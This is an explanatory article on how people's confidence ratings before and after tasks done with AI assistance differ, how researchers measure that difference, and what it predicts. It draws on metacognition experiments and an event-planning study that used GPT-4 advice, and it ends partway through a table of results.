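# Confidence ratings before and after working with AI: what they measure, why they diverge and what they predict

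## What do people rate before and after a task with AI?

A confidence rating is a number that reports how sure a person is that something will go well, or that it went well. Researchers who study how people work with AI often collect these ratings twice: before a task, about how it will go (a prospective rating), and afterwards, about how it went (a retrospective rating). In *Metacognition about the past and future*, Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016) give the example of a student who predicts an exam result beforehand, then estimates it again after the exam but before seeing a grade.

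A person about to work with an AI system can be sure or unsure of several things at once. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat, with AI advice on offer, and put three questions to them before each plan:

- Self-confidence, a person's rating of their own ability at the task: "How confident are you in planning this event?"
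- Confidence in the AI, a rating of how good the system's output will be for the task: "How confident are you in GenAI systems' information for planning this event?"
- Confidence in usability, a rating of how well the person can work with the system on the task: "How confident are you in working with GenAI systems on planning this event?"

People answered on a scale from 1 ("Not confident at all") to 7 ("Very confident"). After handing in the plan, they answered the same questions, reworded in the past tense.

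Usability is the least obvious of these. Someone may believe that an AI system writes excellent plans but doubt that they could get one from it or adapt it to their own case. The participants hardly made this distinction. Their ratings of the AI and of usability correlated at 0.77 before the task and 0.82 after it (1 would be a perfect correlation), and the researchers merged the two. The ratings may have been so closely related partly because everyone had to submit the same ready-made prompt without editing it. People who have to write their own prompts might distinguish more between the two.

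*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) uses "AI confidence" to mean the certainty a system attaches to its own answer. This differs from confidence in the AI, which is a person's opinion of the system.

Psychologists were collecting such ratings before AI assistants existed, as part of the study of metacognition, people's judgement of their own thinking and performance. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) cites a 1979 paper by the psychologist John Flavell, who described children studying material until they said they were ready to recall it. The older children were usually right that they were ready, while the younger ones were usually wrong. Memory researchers began asking people for a judgement on each trial and comparing it with their actual performance.

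Engineers worried instead that people would rely on machines too much or too little. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See cite pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to step in even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Usability testers, who watch people try out software, contributed the practice of asking a short question right after each task. Sauro and Dumas (2009) tested three versions of it in *Comparison of Three One-Question, Post-Task Usability Questionnaires*. Questions about expectations had reached usability testing by 2003, the year of a conference paper by Albert and Dixon listed in the references of O'Reilly's *Measuring the User Experience*.

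### Confidence, trust and reliance

Confidence in the AI is a belief about the quality of its output. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as asking for the AI's output, accepting it, copying it or delegating the task. Lee and See arrange terms like these in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit.

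Each step in the sequence can fail to lead to the next. A translator might be 90% confident that an AI has translated a contract clause correctly, but unwilling to depend on the translation because an error would be expensive. Then the client brings the deadline forward and she pastes the translation in unread. Her confidence is still high and her trust is still low, but she now relies on the AI completely. Raees and Papangelis (2026) also mention in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Lee and See describe the opposite mismatch, in which operators trust a machine and intend to use it but don't, because they have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it is worth.

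A researcher who has measured one of the three therefore has to show that the result carries over to the others. Otherwise, findings can seem to contradict each other. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments on explanations. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones and found that explanations raised trust, which they defined as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues asked people to make sense of a university admissions algorithm and found that explanations made no difference to trust, which they measured with a questionnaire. The two results are compatible because Lai and Tan measured reliance, while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026)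 uses a third measure of trust, an indirect one based on people's estimates of a system's accuracy, which are a form of confidence in the AI.

The three do overlap. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. Trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following, and the rest came from other causes, including measurement noise. Other studies found no such link. Scharowski and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics in AI answers but still relied on AI heavily.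 Such interviews can show that this combination exists, but not how common it is.

None of this shows whether people were wise to rely on the AI. Raees and Papangelis call reliance "appropriate" only when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, so a researcher has to know whether the advice was correct in each case. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on the use of generative AI, makes a similar point about attitudes: a trust score alone, high or low, cannot establish good judgement.

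### Bias and sensitivity

A researcher who knows how the tasks came out can check people's ratings for bias and sensitivity. Bias is average confidence minus average success. Positive bias means overconfidence and negative bias means underconfidence. Sensitivity is how well a person's ratings distinguish the tasks they succeed at from the ones they fail.

These ratings can differ widely. Suppose an analyst checks ten claims with the help of an AI assistant. Before checking each claim, he states the chance that his verdict will be right.

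| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before the task (%) | 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Verdict | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |

His ratings average 70% and he gets seven of ten verdicts right, so his bias is zero. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) compares this kind of match to that of a weather forecaster whose average predicted chance of rain equals the share of days on which it rains.

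But his three failures were tasks 4, 7 and 9, which he had rated at 80%, 70% and 60%. Those ratings average 70%, the same as his ratings for the seven successes. His ratings didn't distinguish the tasks he would get wrong. If he had time to double-check three verdicts and chose the ones he felt least sure of, tasks 2, 5 and 9, he would catch one of his three errors, which is about what he could expect from choosing three tasks at random.

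He could have written 70% all ten times and done no worse. Fleming and colleagues point out that when tasks are equally hard, the best strategy for prospective ratings is to work out one's usual success rate and give it every time. Those ratings are right on average but have no sensitivity, because they don't distinguish successes from failures.

The reverse is possible too. Fleming and Lau imagine a quiz-taker who rates each of her correct answers at 90% and each of her errors at 80%, but gets only 60% of the questions right. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points. Yet anyone who saw her ratings could pick out every error, which makes them far more useful than the analyst's for deciding what to double-check.

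The form of the rating limits what a researcher can calculate. A rating of 70% can be compared directly with how often the person succeeds, but a 4 on a seven-point scale can't, and Fleming and Lau remark that it means little outside the experiment. They also warn against drawing conclusions about insight from a single rating. Someone who rates their memory far above its tested level may dislike giving themselves low marks, or may be unable to tell when their memory fails, and a researcher can't determine which from one rating. Measuring sensitivity takes ratings of many separate tasks.

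Working with AI also makes it difficult to decide whose success to count, because the analyst and the AI produced the verdicts together. Strictly, checking his self-confidence requires a record of what he can do without the AI, and checking his confidence in the AI requires a record of whether its own answers were right.

### Ratings of one task and ratings of many

Each of the analyst's ten ratings is local, meaning it concerns a single task. A global rating concerns a series of tasks, or a person's ability or a system in general. Both kinds can be about future or past performance. Colombatto and colleagues collected local ratings before and after people planned each event, and at the end of the session they asked for a global rating of how good generative AI systems are at planning events.

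People's experience with individual questions (local) affects their opinion of their overall ability (global). Katyal and Fleming give the example of a student who loses confidence over one question in a physics exam, thinks less of their aptitude for physics as a result, and becomes less likely to study it again. The experiments in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* support this. People completed short blocks of a perceptual task and then judged their overall performance. Their judgements rose and fell with their accuracy from block to block, even when the difficulty stayed the same.

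Ratings after each task and ratings at the end are still not interchangeable. In a usability study by Sauro and Dumas, 26 participants did the same five tasks in two versions of a travel expense program. A questionnaire at the end showed clearly that people found one version less usable, but it did little to explain why. The ratings after each task showed that two of the five tasks accounted for most of the difference. For the better two of the three rating formats, the correlation between a participant's average task rating and their overall score was about 0.6 in absolute value, so the overall score was related to the task ratings but was not simply their average.

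If a researcher asks people before a task how well it will go, and afterwards asks them how good the AI is in general, any difference between their answers may come from the change in question rather than from the task.

### How the two ratings can relate

A person might rate an AI system 5 out of 7 before a task and 5 again afterwards. Both ratings may be right, since the person expected decent output and got it.

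Ratings before and after a task may also agree and both be wrong. If the person never noticed errors in the AI's output, doing the task gave them no reason to change their rating. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they did not, such an assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an assistant that had always been right. Persuasion measures reliance, so these figures do not show what ratings participants would have given.

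Ratings before and after a task may agree partly because people stay close to their first number instead of making a second judgement. To avoid this effect, Fleming and colleagues excluded every retrospective rating that directly followed a prospective one.

When the ratings before and after a task differ, the person may have learned something during the task. For example, a rating might drop from 5 to 3 because the AI recommended a venue that closed years ago.

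A rating can also change because the person's standard has changed, which is called response shift. Someone rates their own planning at 6, reads an AI's plan full of contingencies they hadn't considered, then writes their best plan yet and gives themselves a 4. They now expect more of a plan, though their ability has not dropped. Response shift can also hide a change, since a person who improves while raising their standard may write 6 both times.

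A person may also answer a different question the second time, even though the wording is the same. Thielsch et al. (2015), in *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*, asked 57 students to rate the usability of ten websites from screenshots, shown for ten seconds at most, and again after completing a task on each site. On a six-point scale, the average was 3.80 for the ten-second screenshots and 3.82 after use. Across the ten sites, however, the screenshot ratings correlated only weakly with the later ones (0.13 to 0.25) and strongly with how attractive the students found the sites (0.75 to 0.84). Correlations across only ten websites are imprecise, but the gap between these two ranges is wide. The students seem to have judged usability by looks before they had used the sites. People who rate an unfamiliar AI system in advance might similarly judge it by its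 reputation.

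## Why is a rating given after a task usually better informed?

The students who rated websites from a screenshot could judge little except how the sites looked. Similarly, anyone who rates a task in advance cannot observe how it will go, so they infer it from cues, meaning information that seems related to success.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of cues to confidence from the psychologist Koriat. Some are features of the task, such as how hard a word is to memorise. Some are conditions, such as whether the word came at the end of a list, where words are easier to remember. Others come from the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind or how uncomfortable the person felt. Before a task, people can use what they know of its features and conditions, their opinion of their own ability and their memory of similar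 tasks. Afterwards, they can also use the experience of doing it.

In *The role of math anxiety*, Pearl, Thompson and colleagues (2026) told 685 US adults that they would solve 24 fraction problems, six for each arithmetic operation, and asked them to predict how many they would get right. After the last problem, they estimated how many they had got right. The predictions correlated at 0.54 with the actual scores, and the later estimates at 0.76. On average, the predictions missed the score by 5.7 problems and the later estimates by 4.2.

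People also rated how good they were at mathematics. Their forecasts correlated more strongly with these self-ratings (0.73) than with their scores. The estimates they gave afterwards correlated more strongly with their scores (0.76) than with their self-ratings (0.68). People seem to have based their forecasts mainly on their general opinion of themselves, then adjusted for how the problems had gone.

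Education researchers call this improvement the postdiction superiority effect, which is common but depends on the task. Cash and colleagues had 164 people guess what 20 quick sketches depicted. People's estimates of their own scores were off by an average of 2.95 sketches beforehand and 2.36 afterward. Another 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Their estimates were off by an average of 3.5 questions beforehand and 3.7 afterward, which is not a reliable difference.

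Doing a task improves a confidence rating only if successes and failures feel different. The trivia players got 52% of the questions right, which is about chance level. Fleming and Lau point out that at chance level nobody can tell their correct answers from their errors, because the correct answers are lucky guesses. A guess about home runs feels the same whether it is right or wrong, whereas someone who recognises an owl in a scribble can feel that the guess fits.

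### Measuring sensitivity

Pearl and colleagues' correlations compare people with each other, whereas sensitivity is about one person's ratings. Suppose the analyst who checked ten claims with an AI assistant also rates his confidence in each verdict after reaching it.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before (%) | 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
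| Rating after (%) | 90 | 70 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Verdict | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |

The later ratings also average 70%, so his bias is still zero. But if he now double-checks the three verdicts he feels least sure of (4, 5 and 9), he catches two of his three errors instead of one.

Researchers often measure this difference with the area under the type 2 ROC curve, or AUROC2. "Type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own answer, and ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection theory. To draw the curve, choose a cut-off and count every rating at or above it as high. Then calculate two proportions:

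H = the share of successes that got a high rating

F = the share of failures that got a high rating

Lowering the cut-off one step at a time gives a series of points, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. The curve starts at F = 0, H = 0 and ends at F = 1, H = 1. Adding up the strips beneath it gives the area:

AUROC2 = Σ (Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁) × (Hᵢ + Hᵢ₋₁) / 2

For the ratings after the task, a cut-off of 90% gives H = 3/7 and F = 0, since three of the seven successes reached 90% and none of the failures did. A cut-off of 70% gives H = 6/7 and F = 1/3, and at 50% both are 1. The strips have areas of 0, 0.214 and 0.619, which add up to 0.83. The same calculation for the ratings before the task gives exactly 0.50.

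AUROC2 is also the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings do not separate successes from failures at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Subtracting ten points from every rating would leave AUROC2 unchanged, so it measures sensitivity separately from bias.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, covers both. It is the average squared distance between ratings and outcomes:

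Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here f is the rating as a proportion, o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and N is the number of tasks. Lower is better. A rating of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the verdict is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Fleming and Lau give a way of splitting the score into parts:

Brier score = O + C − D

O = ō(1 − ō)

C = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ (fⱼ − ōⱼ)²

D = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ (ōⱼ − ō)²

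O depends only on the overall success rate, ō. C is calibration, the match between each level of the scale, fⱼ, and ōⱼ, the success rate on the Nⱼ tasks that got that rating. A small C is good. D is discrimination, which Fleming and Lau call resolution. It is large when the success rate differs widely between levels of the scale.

| Analyst's ratings | AUROC2 | O | C | D | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
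| Before each task | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.216 |
| After each task | 0.83 | 0.210 | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.154 |
| 70% every time | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |

His calibration is slightly worse after the tasks, because only one in three of the verdicts he rated at 50% was right. His score improves only because his discrimination improves. Before the tasks he would have scored a little better by writing 70% every time.

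Both measures also change with task difficulty. O is 0.21 for someone who succeeds 70% of the time but below 0.05 for someone who succeeds 95% of the time, and AUROC2 tends to be higher on easier tasks. Researchers comparing ratings therefore try to keep difficulty constant or calculate sensitivity relative to performance.

### Predictions on equally hard trials

Fleming and colleagues kept difficulty constant while people judged which of two circles contained more dots. The circles appeared for 0.7 seconds, one with 50 dots and the other with a few more. The researchers first adjusted the difference for each person so that they would be right about 71% of the time, then kept it fixed for 200 trials. After every answer, people rated their chance of having been right, from 50% to 100%. Before every fifth trial, they also predicted whether they would get the next one right. The researchers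 didn't tell them during these trials whether their answers were correct.

The payment rule rewarded honest ratings. The computer drew a number from 1 to 100. If the number was below the person's rating, they won a point for a correct answer and lost one for an error. If it was above the rating, a lottery decided whether they won or lost the point, with the drawn number as the percentage chance of winning. Someone who has a 70% chance of being right but claims 90% will sometimes bet on their own answer when a lottery would have given them better odds, such as when the computer draws 80. If p is the stated chance of being right and s is the real one, the expected payoff is 2ps − p² points, which is 0.49 for an honest 70% and 0.45 for a claimed 90%.

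Among the 39 people analysed, predictions made before answering did not distinguish the trials they would get right from those they would get wrong (AUROC2 was statistically no different from 0.5, which is chance level). Ratings given after answering did distinguish correct answers from errors. These ratings were higher after fast answers than after slow ones and, for answers of the same speed, about four percentage points higher when the answer was correct.

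The predictions failed because people had almost nothing to base them on. The dots had not appeared yet, every trial was equally hard, and only something like a lapse of attention could make one trial different from the next. The researchers had also excluded four people whose predictions hardly varied, though a constant prediction was the best strategy. Each person made only 40 predictions, so the individual estimates of sensitivity were rough. A second measure, designed to correct for differences in performance, gave the same result.

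People were similarly overconfident before and after the trials. Those who were more overconfident in one kind of rating tended to be more overconfident in the other, with a correlation of 0.43, but sensitivity in one was not linked to sensitivity in the other. A researcher could therefore use either rating to learn something about a person's general tendency to rate high or low, but could not use the quality of someone's predictions to judge how well they notice errors afterwards.

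### How past ratings shape the next prediction

Fleming and colleagues also modelled where the predictions came from. In the model that fitted best, a person has a running expectation of success. After each trial, it moves part of the way towards the retrospective rating they have just given:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (latest retrospective rating − old expectation)

The learning rate, α, averaged 0.23, but this example uses 0.2 to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose a woman expects to be right 75% of the time, which is the model's starting value. She feels sure about her next answer and rates it 90%. That is 15 points above her expectation, so her expectation rises by a fifth of the gap, to 78%. The answer after that feels like a guess, and she rates it 60%. That is 18 points below her expectation, so her expectation falls by 3.6 points, to 74.4%.

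Predictions are five trials apart, so the old expectation makes up 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the new one. The five ratings in between make up the other 67%, with the latest rating alone accounting for 20%. When difficulty stays constant, this gives too much weight to the last few answers, and an average over all past trials would predict better.

The researchers compared this with a model in which the expectation moves towards the actual outcome, 100% for a correct answer and 0% for an error. This second model had a similar learning rate, 0.20, but described people's predictions less well, which makes sense because nobody told them the outcomes.

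The rating-based model may also explain why overconfidence carries over from ratings given after a task to ratings given before one. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time but gives retrospective ratings that average 80%. If their expectation starts at a correct 70%, it rises to about 77% after five trials and 79% after ten, then stays near 80%. Only feedback about outcomes could bring it back down. The model covers people's expectations of their own success, and they may update their beliefs about an AI system differently.

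### Ratings before and after giving an answer

People usually know more before a task than Fleming and colleagues' participants did. In *But I Was So Sure!*, Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) gave volunteers 20 seconds to work on each anagram, then showed them a word for about a third of a second and asked whether it was the solution. Wrong words were close to the solution, as TOASTER would be for SENATOR. One group rated their confidence before seeing the word, another after seeing it but before answering, and the third after answering. Since each person gave ratings at only one of these points, nobody had an earlier rating to stay close to.

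The four options ran from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident". In the analysis of 86 people, confidence was related to accuracy in every group. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3 when people gave the rating before seeing the word, 1.5 after seeing it and 1.9 after answering. The difference between 1.3 and 1.9 is well supported, but the evidence that answering adds something beyond seeing the word is weaker (p = 0.046 in a one-sided test).

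People who had not yet seen the word were also more cautious, and underestimated how much they had learned from twenty seconds with the anagram. When they said they were guessing, they went on to be right about 65% of the time, compared with 54% for people who said so after answering.

The anagram results favour the view that people infer their confidence from whatever cues they have, so more cues should make their ratings more accurate. The rival view in this old disagreement about metacognition is that people read their confidence directly from the same memory or evidence that produces the answer. If so, a rating should be equally accurate just before the answer and just after it.

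It is less clear whether giving an answer in itself makes the rating better informed. In *Confidence in action*, Siedlecka, Koculak and Paulewicz (2021) had people press a key if one side of the screen held more dots and do nothing if the other side did, so they made a decision either way. Confidence was somewhat more closely related to accuracy after a key press. When people reported a mistake, they were right to do so 84% of the time after pressing the key and 56% of the time after doing nothing.

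Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, found no evidence that giving an answer first makes confidence ratings more accurate. Their 23 participants judged which of two moving patterns had been on screen longer, and on some trials rated their confidence without giving an answer. The researchers had to infer the missing answers from keys people held down while watching, and their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The link between speed and confidence has stronger support. Filevich and colleagues cite data from many tasks in which nearly everyone was less confident after slower decisions.

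### Differences within a person and between people

Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, compared ratings of single trials (local) and of sets of five (global), made before and after the trials. In 600 trials over two days, 26 participants looked for a higher-contrast patch among six striped ones shown for a fifth of a second. On one day, they predicted how well they would do on the next five trials, then rated each answer after giving it. On the other, they made a prediction before each trial and rated their performance after every five. They gave ratings from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 and got no feedback.

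The researchers split each rating into the person's average for that kind of rating and how far the rating was above or below that average. The averages show whether more confident people do better, and the deviations show whether a person does better when they feel more confident than usual.

| Rating | Odds ratio within a person (95% interval) | Odds ratio between people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
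| Before, next five trials | 1.035 (0.934–1.146) | 1.211 (1.093–1.341) |
| Before, single trial | 1.075 (0.973–1.188) | 1.297 (1.166–1.443) |
| After, last five trials | 1.281 (1.187–1.383) | 1.381 (1.224–1.557) |
| After, single trial | 1.816 (1.682–1.960) | 1.374 (1.198–1.575) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. The ratios here are for a difference of one standard deviation in confidence, a typical amount of variation in the ratings. For someone who is usually right 70% of the time, confidence one standard deviation higher corresponds to about an 81% chance of success at a ratio of 1.82, and 75% at 1.28. The ratios for predictions correspond to only 71%, and both are statistically compatible with no relationship or, as Otomo and Kawachi stress, a weak one.

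People's average confidence was related to their average accuracy in all four conditions. But 26 people is a small sample for estimating differences between people, however many trials each person does, so these ratios are less certain than you might expect from the number of trials.

One kind of relationship can easily exist without the other. For example, two analysts might each predict their success on 50 claims. One predicts 85% on average and gets 80% right, and the other predicts 65% and gets 60% right. A manager could tell from their average predictions which analyst to give the next difficult job. But if each analyst's predictions vary at random from claim to claim, neither analyst could use them to decide which claims to double-check.

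Otomo and Kawachi also found that people predicted higher success when they had recently given high ratings, which fits Fleming and colleagues' learning model. Recent accuracy was related only to predictions of single trials. Neither recent ratings nor recent accuracy reliably predicted how well a person would do next. The findings do not prove that people build predictions from past ratings, because people may simply go through spells of giving high or low numbers.

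### One rating per person

A study that collects one rating per person can only compare people with each other. Suppose 200 employees each predict how well they will write a report with an AI assistant, and the more confident ones write better reports. That relationship could come entirely from lasting differences in writing skill or experience with the assistant. The company might use the ratings to decide whom to train, but it would have no evidence that any employee can tell in advance which of their own reports will go badly.

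The same limit applies to the correlations of 0.54 and 0.76 in the fraction experiment. But Pearl and colleagues also asked for a rating after each problem, so they could compare each person's ratings across problems. People with more anxiety about mathematics underestimated their total scores more, yet they were slightly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The second relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.10), and earlier work had not found it. With only the overall estimates, the researchers would have seen that anxious people judged their total scores less accurately, but not that they might judge individual answers better.

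If each person does several tasks, researchers can subtract the person's average rating from each of their ratings and test whether the difference predicts success. Having more tasks per person makes this within-person comparison more precise, while comparisons between people become more precise with more participants.

A researcher can calculate average bias from one rating per person, but the result may not carry over to other tasks. Fleming and colleagues found overconfidence before and after the trials, whereas Otomo and Kawachi found underconfidence in all four conditions. The fraction solvers were also underconfident, by 3.0 problems before and 2.5 after. In the experiments by Cash and colleagues, people were slightly overconfident about the sketches both before and after. On the trivia questions, their average prediction was about right, but afterwards they underestimated their score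 by almost two questions.

The rating scales may explain part of this. Fleming and colleagues' scale started at 50%, so someone choosing ratings at random would average 75%, above the actual success rate of 67%. Otomo and Kawachi's scale started at 0%, so random ratings would average 50%, below the target success rate of 71%. Careless or uncertain ratings would therefore look like overconfidence in the first experiment and underconfidence in the second. The experiments also differed in the task, the payment and whether people had feedback during practice, and no one has tested which difference mattered.

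### From dots to work with AI

Dot and pattern tasks are useful because they remove nearly everything a person could know in advance, but for the same reason their results on predictions probably don't carry over to work with AI. Someone about to summarise a contract with an AI system knows how long the contract is and may remember how the system handled the last one. When Colombatto and colleagues asked people about each event separately, they could consider how hard that event looked. With cues like these, predictions might well separate easy tasks from hard ones, as they did to some extent with anagrams.

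People do not always use the cues they have. Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, played 204 people a sequence of tones and then, three seconds later, another that was either the same or different. The different sequences were easy to tell apart in half of the sessions and hard in the other half. Before hearing the second sequence, people rated their memory of the first or placed a bet on their answer. They learned the result of every trial, so they could have noticed which sessions were easier. Their accuracy was clearly higher in the easy sessions, as were their ratings after answering, but their earlier ratings and bets were not. The bets still separated successes from failures better than the memory ratings did, so how well people predict their performance depends partly on what the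 researcher asks for.

After a task, people who work with AI may have poorer cues to how well they did than people who count dots. Someone who answers a question alone can notice whether they hesitated, changed their mind or found the answer at once. When an AI system writes the answer, its speed is no guide to how well the user understands the question, and a fluent wrong answer can be as easy to read as a right one. The user is then in much the same position as the trivia players, whose wrong guesses felt no different from their right ones.

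None of these experiments tested that directly, and Fleming and colleagues caution that their findings on how past ratings shape predictions may not hold even for memory or general knowledge. But if ratings given after a task are better because of what people notice while doing it, their advantage over predictions should be largest when people work out part of the answer themselves or check the AI's output, and smallest when they accept the output unread.

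## What happened when people rated themselves and the AI before and after each task?

In two experiments, Colombatto and colleagues asked people to plan events and collected ratings before and after every plan. In the first, 200 people chose whether to see AI advice. In the second, the researchers decided at random which of 300 people would see it. People who saw the advice could still work out the steps alone, check the suggestions against their own ideas, or paste the suggestions in unread.

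Colombatto and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in October 2025, and no journal version seems to have appeared. A Microsoft Research grant supported the work, and two of the three authors, Rintel and Tankelevitch, work for Microsoft, which makes generative AI tools. The researchers registered their main analyses before collecting the data and put the data and code online.

### The event-planning task

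For the first experiment, the researchers recruited US adults in February and March 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants' ages and genders roughly matched those of the US population, and about a third of them had never used generative AI. Each person planned four events in random order: a one-day team-building retreat for colleagues at a school, an office open house to attract job candidates, a weekend camping trip and a dinner party at home. Whoever wrote the most complete plan for an event would win $10.

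People typed each plan into a text box next to a button for getting information from a generative AI system. The button came with a note that they could rely on the system as much or as little as they wanted and that such systems make mistakes. Anyone who pressed it saw a ready-made prompt, submitted it and got an answer two seconds later. The researchers had obtained the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 before the experiment, so everyone who asked about the same event saw the same advice, in bullet points for some people and full prose for others.

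The researchers had also deleted one step from each answer without telling anyone. They removed catering from the advice for the retreat, presentations from the open house, transport from the camping trip and invitations from the dinner party. If a plan included the deleted step, its writer had not got it from the advice.

Before and after each plan, people rated themselves, the AI and its usability. People who had not looked at the AI's advice had to imagine having seen it for the later ratings, so their ratings of the AI were guesses both before and after.

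The researchers merged the ratings of the AI and of its usability, which shared about 59% of their variation before the task and 67% after it (correlations of 0.77 and 0.82). Some of the remaining variation is noise, since each rating came from a single question. Using either rating alone gave much the same results, with one exception. Among people who looked at the advice, the more they copied, the less their later usability ratings depended on their earlier ones (p = 0.031). Their ratings of the AI's information showed no such pattern (p = 0.917). With so many tests, this one result is only weak evidence that people were judging two different things.

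### Who asked for advice

Looking at the advice took a couple of clicks and a few seconds, and people did it for 81% of events. Of the 200 participants, 126 looked every time and 16 never did.

The researchers used a regression to relate each decision to the ratings the person had just given. The regression works with the odds of asking, which are the chance of asking divided by the chance of not asking. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio.

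| One standard deviation higher in | Coefficient | Odds ratio for asking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | 1.64 | 5.2 (3.0–8.8) |
| Self-confidence | −1.68 | 0.19 (0.10–0.35) |

Suppose a man has an 81% chance of asking for advice, or odds of about 4.3 to 1. If his confidence in the AI were one standard deviation higher, the odds would rise to about 22 to 1 (a 96% chance). If his self-confidence were one standard deviation higher instead, the odds would fall to about 0.8 to 1 (a 44% chance). If both were one standard deviation higher, the effects would almost cancel out and his chance would be 80%.

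The model has a separate baseline for each participant, so these figures apply to one person with a given baseline. The percentages would change less across the whole sample, because many people asked every time, regardless of how they felt about a particular event.

The study didn't manipulate people's confidence, so the odds ratios don't show that making someone more confident in the AI would make them ask more often. The odds ratios also combine differences between people with differences within the same person across tasks. A nervous planner who asks about every event and a keen camper who skips the advice only for the camping trip both contribute to the same coefficient. In earlier work on chess by Chong and colleagues, people's use of AI suggestions depended mainly on their self-confidence, whereas in this study self-confidence and confidence in the AI mattered about equally.

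People's earlier ratings mattered much less once they had the advice in front of them. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance as the cosine similarity between a person's plan and the advice, which represents each text as a list of numbers and scores how closely the two lists match, here from 0 to 1 (closest). Similarity was only 0.03 lower for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence, and 0.02 higher for each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI. Two people four standard deviations apart in self-confidence would therefore be expected to differ by only 0.12.

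One reason may be that many of the people who doubted the AI or felt sure of themselves had not asked for advice, which left a more uniform group. People who had asked could also judge the advice by reading it instead of having to predict its quality. People's general opinions at the end of the session, such as how good AI systems are at planning events, were not reliably related to how much they copied either. People who used generative AI more often in daily life copied somewhat more. The paper's discussion calls this relationship high, but the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

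Among plans written with advice, 53% had a similarity above 0.80. The researchers describe these as largely copied, and many probably were. But 5% of the plans by people who declined the advice also scored above 0.80. Two plans for the same dinner party will share many steps and words, and some people may have consulted their own AI system.

### Assigning the advice at random

People who ask for advice differ from people who decline it, so the first experiment could not show how the advice itself affected their ratings. In the second experiment, from August to October 2024, the researchers assigned 146 people to receive AI advice and 154 to go without. Everyone planned the first and fourth events alone. For the second and third events, the advice group saw the advice whether they wanted it or not, and could use or ignore it.

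The researchers deleted two more steps from each answer. The camping advice, which already left out transport, now also left out reserving a campsite and preparing meals. The researchers also dropped the usability question and slightly reworded the others to refer clearly to the event a person was about to plan or had just planned.

In a pilot with 35 usable participants, advice had strongly affected how ratings of the AI changed, and the researchers calculated that a sample of 35 would be enough to detect this effect. They planned for 200 people to be safe, and said in advance that they would add 100 more if a Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, was inconclusive. The analysis was inconclusive, so they increased the sample to 300.

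### What a flatter slope means

Colombatto and colleagues compared ratings before and after a plan by converting them to standard scores, which give each rating as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. They then predicted the later rating from the earlier one, with separate slopes for people with and without advice. A slope of 1 would mean that someone who started one standard deviation above another person would be expected to end one above them too, while a slope of 0 would mean that the earlier rating didn't help predict the later one.

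| Rating | Experiment | Slope with advice | Slope without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Optional advice | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Self-confidence | Random advice | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Confidence in the AI | Optional advice | 0.45 | 0.63 |
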